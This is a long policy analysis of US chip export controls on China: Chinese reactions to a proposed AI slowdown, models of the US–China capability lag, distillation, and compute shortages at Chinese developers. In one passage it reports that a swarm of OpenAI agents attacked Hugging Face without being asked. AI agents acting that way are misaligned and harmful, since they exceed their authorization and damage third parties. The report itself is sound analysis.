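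Chen also identifies a reason for China to catch up that is unrelated to the controls. He names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in cyber conflict, in which software finds weaknesses on an industrial scale and AI is used against AI. An American model that can break into Chinese systems is a threat to China no matter how many chips it can buy. The controls may add to Beijing's desire to catch up, but much of that desire would remain even if the United States repealed them completely.

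### Better chips or more powerful models

China could be running one race to make enough good chips at home that no foreign government can cut it off, and another to build more powerful models than American developers. A slowdown would limit models, so supporters of the hardening argument have to show that the controls speed up the model race, but most of their evidence is about chips.

Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far short of demand, according to the Wall Street Journal report. Even if each one equalled an H200, a year's output would be smaller than the 879,000 H200s and equivalents that Washington approved in the six months to May. Beijing therefore held back a supply that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, could not have replaced within the year. If Beijing's first aim had been to have the most powerful model soon, it would probably have let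 the chips in.

In the longer run, chip independence may also help China build more powerful models. If guaranteed customers help Huawei improve its chips, Chinese developers could have more computing power in 2030 than they would have had as Nvidia's customers. The argument that controls harden China's race incentives is more plausible over that period than over the next two years.

How much Huawei can contribute depends on the number of its chips as well as their quality. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Divergence without divorce*, argue that the American restrictions speed up China's push for substitutes. They point to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of its Ascend processors into one system and, they say, performs as well as Western equivalents. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, accepts in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that many weaker chips can make up for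 a few strong ones, but only to a point. In his view, total computing power is what counts. If a system needs several Ascend chips to match one Nvidia chip, China has to make several times as many.

The controls on chipmaking equipment make this difficult. Huawei has put many of its newest chips into one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The research firm Epoch AI estimates that the centre has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, reported that its total capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but the figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is weak evidence of growth in the advanced ones that AI needs. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert quoted by Global Times, says the remaining bottleneck is the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

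DeepSeek's next model, V5, will be a better test. The company has been training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal report, who say success would show that Chinese hardware can handle large-scale frontier training. Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one. Huawei and another Chinese chip designer, Cambricon, supported V4 on the day DeepSeek released a preview of it in April 2026, according to the weekly digest of China's National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security Technology.

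DeepSeek has had trouble training on Huawei chips before. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, which officials had encouraged it to use, and had gone back to Nvidia's. In that case the push for independence slowed a frontier model. If V5 comes out late or weak, it will be a second example. If it is strong and on time, it will show that Chinese hardware has become good enough to train it, though DeepSeek might still have finished sooner on Nvidia chips.

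Two studies find that Chinese developers adapted considerably to the controls. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) used traces in published code to work out which chips developers had used to train recent Chinese models, including Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. It found that some companies still had access to restricted chips and that others had used better software to train leading models on permitted chips such as the H20. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of Chinese AI development. DeepSeek responded by building its V3 and R1 models on H800s and using less computation.

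Both studies show that the controls did less damage than their designers hoped, but not that Chinese AI advanced faster than it would have without them. For the controls to have sped it up, the gains from better software would have to outweigh the loss of hardware, and developers with plenty of chips can use efficient software too. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba told The Wall Street Journal that a lack of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research in the past year. So far there is reasonable evidence that the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking, but poor evidence that they have sped up the development of Chinese frontier models.

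It is also uncertain whether Beijing is trying to win a race for the most powerful model. The Transformer article notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power into one national project, which a serious state attempt to build AGI would require.

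Individual companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, though they spend far less on it than their American rivals. The controls may also partly explain the government's modest plans. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says in the article that it would not make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on larger models when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If she is right, plentiful chips might draw China further into the race for the most powerful model, contrary to the hardening argument.

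Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had already criticised the idea of a US–China race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), thinks the idea could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Americans believe China is racing towards superintelligence and act to stop it, China may start racing in response. Chen's alarm about Claude Mythos could be an early sign of this, since it shows a senior security official treating the most capable American models as a threat. But in his article he asks for better chips and defences, and none of the published accounts has him proposing a national effort to build superintelligence.

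### Whether speed crowds out caution

There is little direct evidence that the controls have made Chinese developers or regulators less careful. No case has come to light in which a company cut its safety tests or an official weakened a rule because of the controls, though China's secrecy about internal decisions would make one hard to find.

This mechanism does exist, and Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". His paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians and companies argue that a country has to give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rival. He means the argument to apply to China as well, but he introduces it with American speakers, including President Trump, Vice President Vance, OpenAI and Google. The Transformer article adds SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required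 safety tests before the release of powerful models. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

Fear of a rival was enough for these arguments to succeed in a country with no shortage of advanced chips and no foreign power restricting its supply. Chinese companies could make the same case against regulation at home even if Washington lifted every control, as long as American models stayed ahead.

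Chinese regulation has grown, at least on paper, while the controls have been in force. Examples include the May 2026 policy on AI agents and the planned mandatory standard. Chen calls for chip research, but also for a national platform to monitor AI's risks and for faster legislation, complaining that the law lags behind the technology. Tighter American controls have evidently not stopped Chinese officials from writing rules, but the officials' statements don't show whether they would have written stricter ones under less pressure.

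The closest thing to testimony from inside China is about American rhetoric rather than chips. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan that opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark. But Washington had agreed earlier that month to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and by this account that concession did nothing to offset the damage.

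## Why a slowdown can look like surrender to Beijing

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and tighter limits on China's access to chips. Beijing and the Chinese press responded within days. Their response is the most direct evidence so far of how they react when an American proposes restraint and chip controls together. It is imperfect evidence, because Amodei runs a company and could not offer Beijing anything on Washington's behalf.

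### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says two things changed his mind about slowing down. AI systems now do a growing share of building their successors, and he fears that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. An incident in July also alarmed him, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage.

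Amodei wants to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and to use the time to make them safer, but he does not ask anyone to stop training models. Under his proposal, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

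Amodei's requests about China are much more specific. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and to act against smuggling and remote access. He also wants to stop companies in authoritarian countries from using distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) without permission. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". The remote-access rule of November 2026 partly met one of these requests.

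Amodei's proposal, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises it, lets democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China could pull ahead. Amodei thinks this would be dangerous for two reasons. Chinese projects would take risks with AI safety that American companies are trying to prevent, and even if they avoided an accident, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

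Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei does not fully demonstrate the military danger he asserts. A country with the best model still needs factories, minerals, energy and trained units to build and use drones. Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window" and tempt it to act before the lead became permanent.

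Amodei has not softened this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, he says his international aim is to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

### Freezes, ceilings and half speed

How much time the United States can gain by slowing down depends on the lag between the best American models and the best Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, cites an average lag of about seven months from Epoch AI. The article adds two months because American developers often keep their best models in-house before releasing them. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has put the American lead at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Eight months is a reasonable working figure.

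Capability can be measured in months of progress at the normal pace. Suppose American developers are at month 20 and Chinese developers are at month 12. If a freeze stops both sides on the same date, the gap stays at eight months for as long as the agreement lasts.

A ceiling sets the same limit for both sides. If it is at month 20, the Americans have to stop at once, while the Chinese can continue and catch up in eight months.

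If there is no agreement and the Americans alone slow to half speed, then after sixteen months they have advanced by eight months' worth of progress and the Chinese by sixteen. Both are at month 28 and the American lead is gone. At normal speed the Americans would have reached month 28 in eight months, so slowing down has given them eight more months to get there, the same length as their original lead.

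A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer but does not increase the total delay. At three-quarters speed, an eight-month lead lasts 32 months, and the total delay is still eight months. In general, if the lead is *L* months and the leader moves at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months and the total delay is *L* months.

This is the reason for Amodei's limit, and it is also a problem for his plan. He wants an extra year or two, but an eight-month lead cannot provide that even if the Americans use all of it. Either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down as well. Tighter chip controls could achieve both. In an earlier policy paper, Anthropic argued that action against chip smuggling and distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", the same year or two that Amodei wants to gain. A Chinese reader would therefore be right to interpret the essay's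 slowdown and chip controls as parts of one plan.

The calculation assumes that China keeps its speed when the United States slows down. ChinaTalk's author doubts this. Chinese developers learn from American models by distillation and by copying proven methods, and without that help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If an American slowdown also cut Chinese progress to three-quarters of its normal speed, a half-speed United States would keep its lead for 32 months instead of 16 and gain 16 months of delay. The author takes this as a reason to think that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China. But the estimate of China's dependence is rough, and the three-quarters figure is only an illustration.

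Chip controls have a similar effect in these calculations because they also slow the follower. The table shows the gap under each arrangement, assuming that it starts at eight months and that controls halve Chinese progress.

| Arrangement | American speed | Chinese speed | Gap after 8 months | Gap after 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | None | None | 8 months | 8 months |
| Ceiling at the present American level | None | Full | None | None |
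| The same ceiling with chip controls | None | Half | 4 months | None |
| The United States slows alone | Half | Full | 4 months | None |
| The United States slows and keeps chip controls | Half | Half | 8 months | 8 months |

A ceiling appears fair to the side that is behind because it lets that side catch up, but catching up takes chips. If controls halve China's speed, it needs sixteen months to reach the ceiling instead of eight, and a one-year agreement will expire before it gets there. If reaching the ceiling takes more chips than China can obtain, the ceiling is effectively a freeze for China. If both countries move at half speed, the gap never closes, which is roughly what Amodei's plan would produce if the controls worked as he hopes.

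Even if China reached a ceiling on how capable models may be, it would not match the United States, because the ceiling would not limit how many copies of a model each country could run. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American developers have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The American developers could run far more copies under the ceiling and would be better placed to race ahead when it ended.

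However, Beijing caused some of the shortage that would make a ceiling unfair, because it kept out most of the licensed H200s.

### How China replied

As far as published accounts show, two ministries responded. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and called for open and inclusive development. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents this as an answer to Amodei's demand for chip restrictions. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Party newspaper Global Times, presents it as an answer to the talk of slowing down. Guo's quoted words fit either reading, since he mentioned neither chips nor a slower pace.

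The Ministry of Commerce's response to the essay is less certain. Stan, citing Global Times, reports that the ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The News International reports instead that the ministry rejected an accusation by American government agencies that Chinese companies were distilling American models. If both reports describe the same statement, the ministry may have been answering the agencies rather than Amodei. Its remark is therefore poor evidence of an official position on slowing down.

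State newspapers went much further. On 14 September, a China Daily editorial called the essay, and the support for it from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, a "coordinated play". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the editorial as saying that the aims were to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The editorial also objected that American companies were drafting rules for everyone without China. It argued, The Straits Times reports, that restrictions on China were spreading to software because the controls on chips and equipment had failed.

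A Global Times commentary called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrongly credits that phrase to Xi Jinping, whose reply would have carried the most authority. The commentary also warned that shutting China out of AI innovation would markedly increase the risk of losing control of the technology, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*.

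Global Times also interviewed researchers and industry observers, who criticized the essay for different reasons. Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wants to hold China back and widen the American lead while accepting that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed to a commercial motive, since Anthropic competes with Chinese companies' open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as decisive for national security.

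Others rejected the slowdown itself. Ma Jihua, the telecoms analyst, told Qi that no company would really slow down, saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, dismissed the talk of runaway AI as a story that protects investors' interests. Dropping the chip demands would address Xiang's complaint but not Ma's or Li's objections.

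Qi's article also shows why such commentary is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if someone offered it a limit. By 16 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson had ruled out a moratorium on AI development, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Qi's experts treated their position and Amodei's as two versions of the same effort to contain China, so they counted both slowing down and refusing to slow down as containment.

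### The case for calling it surrender

Together, the Chinese replies contain most of the surrender argument, though none sets it out in full. The argument is that a country that accepts limits while it is behind makes its lower rank permanent. If it accepts them under pressure, it teaches its rival that pressure works, and its leaders then have to defend the concession at home.

The claim about rank holds for a freeze, but not for a ceiling that the follower has enough chips to reach. The claim fits Amodei's plan well because he openly says the United States should keep its lead. But a lead in frontier models is only one kind of rank. Bauschard lists others, such as robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in ordinary institutions, and China could keep advancing in all of them even if frontier models stopped improving. China's main AI plan already prioritizes that kind of progress.

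China's history with nuclear weapons suggests that its willingness to accept a limit depends heavily on the rank the limit would give it. In 1963, when it had not yet tested a bomb, Beijing denounced the partial test ban agreed by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as an attempt to preserve their monopoly. It tested its first weapon the following year. In 1996, weeks after finishing its last series of tests, it signed a complete test ban, although its arsenal was still far smaller than the American one. If Beijing thinks of AI in the same way, it might agree to stay somewhat behind the United States once it had the capabilities it considered essential. But AI has no threshold as clear as a first bomb test, and nobody outside the leadership knows which capabilities those would be.

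The claim about pressure is weaker, at least as applied to this essay. Coercion normally comes with an offer to end the pressure in return for compliance. Amodei makes no such offer, because he wants the chip controls to stay whether or not China accepts limits. Beijing would have good reason to refuse because agreeing would bring no relief from the controls, rather than because it would be giving in to pressure.

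Beijing does accept some agreements reached under pressure. In the 2025 truce, as NDTV describes it, China guaranteed supplies of rare earths, metals that high-tech industry depends on, in return for lower American tariffs. China had a strong position because it could cut off something the United States needed, and each government could show its public a concession by the other. A slowdown on Amodei's terms would give Xi no American concession to show.

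There is hardly any direct evidence about how much accepting a slowdown would hurt Xi politically at home. He does not face elections, and the newspapers that attacked Amodei's proposal would praise an agreement if the leadership told them to. The people he would have to persuade are probably officials and generals, whose objections rarely become public. Security officials might well be among the hardest to convince, because their minister, Chen Yixin, had just described AI as an arena of great-power rivalry. This is a guess based on how the system works. No leak or published dispute shows a Chinese official suffering politically for supporting restraint.

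The domestic political risk of a slowdown is much easier to see in Washington. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and called the slowdown campaign a conspiracy that benefits China. Chinese newspapers were meanwhile calling the same proposal a plot against China, so each side thought a slowdown would help the other. China's complaint about chips cannot fully explain the opposition, since Trump had no such complaint and still rejected the idea. Hsiao reports that European governments, which were not competing for the lead, also said that halting AI was not an option.

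The Chinese replies were also less hostile than their harshest phrases suggest. China Daily attacked the American executives, but in the same editorial it said the two countries should cooperate on dangers neither could manage alone, and it welcomed the planned dialogue on AI safety. TC260's warning about self-improving AI came out the same day. Beijing was evidently willing to discuss the danger that worried Amodei while rejecting his terms. But neither text contained an offer to slow anything down, so they are evidence of interest in talks but not of willingness to accept a limit.

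### If the essay had left out chips

Beijing would probably not have agreed to a slowdown even if Amodei had never mentioned chips. Chinese readers would have known that the existing controls were still in force. Amodei would still have aimed to preserve the American lead, and the plan would still have been for democracies to settle their rules among themselves. Even if Beijing had liked the offer, it could not have taken it up because Trump refused. The Washington Post, as relayed by The Insider, judged a strict agreement unlikely because of both Beijing's scepticism and Trump's position.

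Without the chip demands, Beijing's reply might have been milder. Xiang would have lacked his main argument, and officials would have found it harder to present a safety proposal as a trade measure. American advocates of a slowdown would still have had to answer the charge that they wanted to stay ahead, but their own demands would not have supported it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The News International that Beijing sees an irony in Washington asking for cooperation while limiting the computing power that cooperation would need.

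In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says he thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing to superintelligence, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

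Beijing would find it hard to describe such a pause as an attempt to stay ahead, since the United States would be giving up part of its lead every month. If Chinese regulators then held back a model that Chinese developers had the chips to train, or proposed a ceiling of their own, that would show that American terms had been a large part of the problem. If Chinese developers used the pause to catch up and officials still refused to discuss a limit, the chip demands in Amodei's essay would look like a pretext. But the United States could find out only by giving up some of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

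A government could test whether chip controls keep Beijing from accepting a limit on AI by making it two offers. One would set a limit and leave the controls in place, and the other would set the same limit but allow China enough chips to reach it. If Beijing rejected both, the controls were not the obstacle. If it accepted only the offer with chips, the controls were at least part of the obstacle, although Beijing might simply want the chips. Only its conduct after receiving them would show whether it meant to keep to the limit.

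## How far compute scarcity slows Chinese developers

The scarcity argument starts from the claim that a compute shortage already slows Chinese developers as a pause would. If so, Washington gets part of the benefit of an agreement without negotiating one. But people who want a pause usually want it both to delay dangerous capabilities and to give developers time to make their models safer first. A shortage can cause the delay without developers using the extra time for safety work.

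### What the companies report

On 18 November 2026, a day before the new limits on rented chips took effect, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the limits would probably slow the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. The Chinese news site TMTPost reports that he described both rented and self-built computing power as constrained. Tencent expects little harm to its cloud business, which mostly runs inference. Chief strategy officer James Mitchell said that the company's more efficient models need only a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips.

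Tencent is not short of money. It made capital investments of 81.4 billion yuan between July and September, more than the roughly 79 billion it invested in all of 2025.

Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to regain its previous pace only in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head.

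Smaller developers have fewer alternatives when compute is scarce. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months but would expect to need a year or longer if it lost all its foreign capacity, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The source thinks that Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027 and that data centres in China could not make up the shortfall. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but another source says it may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

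The shortage also affects users. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read to give training priority, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologised for limiting use after an update. The engineers in the same report who complained of slower research said the slowdown mainly affected the launch of new models, and they only partly blamed the shortage.

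DeepSeek's choice fits poorly with the comparison to a pause. In a pause, developers would stop training more powerful models while people kept using the existing ones. DeepSeek instead cut back its service to protect work on its next model.

The companies' statements are credible, since executives have little reason to tell investors that a product will be late. Some pessimistic accounts may also be missing from the public record. A widely shared post by Shanghai venture capitalist Bob Chen, "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", was later taken down, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

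Export controls did not cause every delay. Zhipu's model was late partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot limited use after popular releases, but even a company with plenty of chips can have more demand than it can serve. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon does not expect to meet customers' demand for computing power this year or next.

Beijing's own import policy also contributes to the scarcity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the computing power of about 2.8 million H100s, including chips it uses remotely. If 600,000 H200s really are in Hong Kong, letting them into the mainland would add about a fifth to that supply. The delays at Tencent and Moonshot are still forced restraint, but lifting the American controls alone would not end the delays.

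### From a shortage of chips to a delay

Estimates of China's disadvantage in computing power vary with what they compare. Epoch AI puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a gap of about fourteen to one. The gap between individual sites matters for training, because the chips have to work together. For the two countries as a whole, 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at about sixteen to one. EconoTimes reports one researcher's estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China 10%, or seven to one.

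A disadvantage of this size can be turned into a delay. Suppose the leader trains a model today, and the follower has a fraction *f* of the leader's compute. The follower's compute grows *h*-fold a year. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for any given capability, *g*-fold a year. After *t* years, the follower can manage the equivalent of *f* × (*g* × *h*)^*t* of the leader's original training run. It matches the model when that product reaches one, which gives

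*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g* × *h*)

If efficiency triples each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 25 months to match the leader's current capability when its own compute does not grow (*h* = 1). If its compute grows fivefold a year, it needs about ten months.

Because the formula uses logarithms, a one-off loss of chips adds less to the delay than slower growth does. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power. If Chinese developers lost all of them and their remaining compute still grew fivefold a year, the delay would lengthen by little more than a month. If their compute stopped growing, the delay would lengthen by 15 months. The November rule will therefore have its largest effect if it keeps Chinese developers from expanding their compute. Companies that depend more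 on rented chips can suffer much more than the average, as Moonshot expects to.

The formula gives the time the follower needs to match the leader's current model. Most published lags instead measure how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. The backward-looking gap depends on how fast the leader has been growing, so the same formula gives it when the leader's growth rate replaces *h*.

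The two gaps differ after a sudden cut in supply. If both sides' compute has been growing fivefold a year, both gaps are ten months in the example above. If the follower's compute then stops growing, the follower needs 25 months to match the leader's latest model, but the backward-looking gap is still ten months at first and reaches about 17 months a year later. A short lag in mid-2026 therefore doesn't show that the November rule will have little effect.

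### Why the measured lag is shorter

The seven-month lag that Epoch AI reports is an average since 2023, during which the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the same index between January and May 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

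In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published a similar result for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as American models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model almost seven months older. Open models had been six to ten months behind in the institute's tests through most of 2025, so the lag shrank while the chip controls were in force.

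Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on the test. By scaling01's calculation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on an index consisting mostly of coding and agent tasks, but four to five months behind on Epoch AI's broader index. British and American government testers then found K3 far behind the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

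Even so, a lag of four to seven months is much shorter than a tenfold or sixteenfold shortage of compute would suggest. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, probably explains most of the difference. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored only 28.9%, so a model can be too small for distillation to transfer most of the larger model's ability. Epoch AI guesses, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

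80,000 Hours puts the observed lag at about six and a half months, against the 13 that researchers would expect from compute alone. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, an effect like having four times as many chips. These figures fit the formula, which gives a delay of about 12 months for a sixteenfold disadvantage, threefold annual efficiency gains and fivefold annual growth in compute. Four times as many chips would reduce the disadvantage to fourfold and the delay to about six months. The match is not independent proof, because other plausible growth rates would give different delays.

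Developers also learn from what their rivals publish, or just from seeing that something works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI doubts that such copying could make up for a tenfold compute shortage. A copied method still requires a new training run, which may take three months, and American developers can copy Chinese methods too. Epoch AI also doesn't expect developers with few chips to invent better methods faster than their rivals. Testing ideas takes experiments, which use most of the compute at large AI companies.

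Efficiency may improve much faster than threefold a year for a developer that is catching up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the least training compute any model used to reach a given level of capability fell roughly 60-fold each year. A reader who replied to the version on the forum LessWrong thought 60 too high for several reasons, but three too low for catching up. The reader considered annual falls of 16-fold to 26-fold in the cost of a given test score reasonable, or perhaps slightly high.

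The table gives the delay for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute under different assumptions.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Follower's compute stands still | Follower's compute doubles each year | Follower's compute grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

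If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, chip controls can do little to slow Chinese developers. Stopping the growth of Chinese compute entirely would add only two months to their delay, compared with 15 months if efficiency improves threefold a year. But the high estimates count everything that helps a follower catch up, including distillation. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, the follower's efficiency will improve more slowly, and each chip it lacks will delay it longer. Chip controls and measures against distillation therefore strengthen each other.

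Chinese developers also have more compute than American rules were meant to allow them. They use smuggled chips as well as rented ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. The lag observed until mid-2026 therefore resulted from controls that were only partly enforced, and stricter enforcement could lengthen it.

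### The gap in 2027

By November 2026 the lag seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the lag could reach nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. The gap had looked much smaller in July, when The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the difference in performance had fallen to 6%, from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. But the July and November comparisons use different measures, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that counted slightly against Chinese models.

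Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, expects the AI gap between the United States and China to widen throughout 2027, until Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can supply enough chips. He told CNBC that very large training runs would suffer most, according to VietnamPlus' *Khoảng cách công nghệ AI Mỹ-Trung Quốc có thể nới rộng*. China may already have enough computing power for smaller open models. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, also told Global Times that the gap "could persist for quite some time".

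Chip controls and barriers to distillation are likely to affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the lack of rented chips mainly threatens pretraining, the long run that gives a model its basic abilities. Barriers to distillation have a quicker effect, because Chinese developers use American outputs in post-training, when they refine a model for particular tasks. Zhipu's recent releases fit this account. Its delayed model, GLM-5.5, has about three trillion parameters, but in November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of that size.

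How long the gap stays wide depends largely on Chinese chips. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But that share could rise because imports fall, so a higher share would not necessarily mean that developers have enough processors. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

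Predictions by people in the industry have been unreliable. In January 2026 Zhipu's Tang Jie said that the gap with the United States might be widening (Mint, *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*). In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Five months later, Zhipu's next large model was late.

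A forecast that scaling01 made before the November rule offers a better check. It was that, if the trend among the leading Chinese models continued, one of them would match Claude Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index in March 2027, or by June at the latest. If none has done so by June, Chinese progress will have slowed, but it will still be unclear how much of the slowdown was due to chips and how much to the barriers against distillation.

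### Whether slower is safer

A longer lag can make people outside China's AI companies safer. AISI treats the lag as time for network defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same skills. The lag of four to seven months is short, and a few more months would help. But the benefit depends on how defenders use the time, and it doesn't require any caution from Chinese developers.

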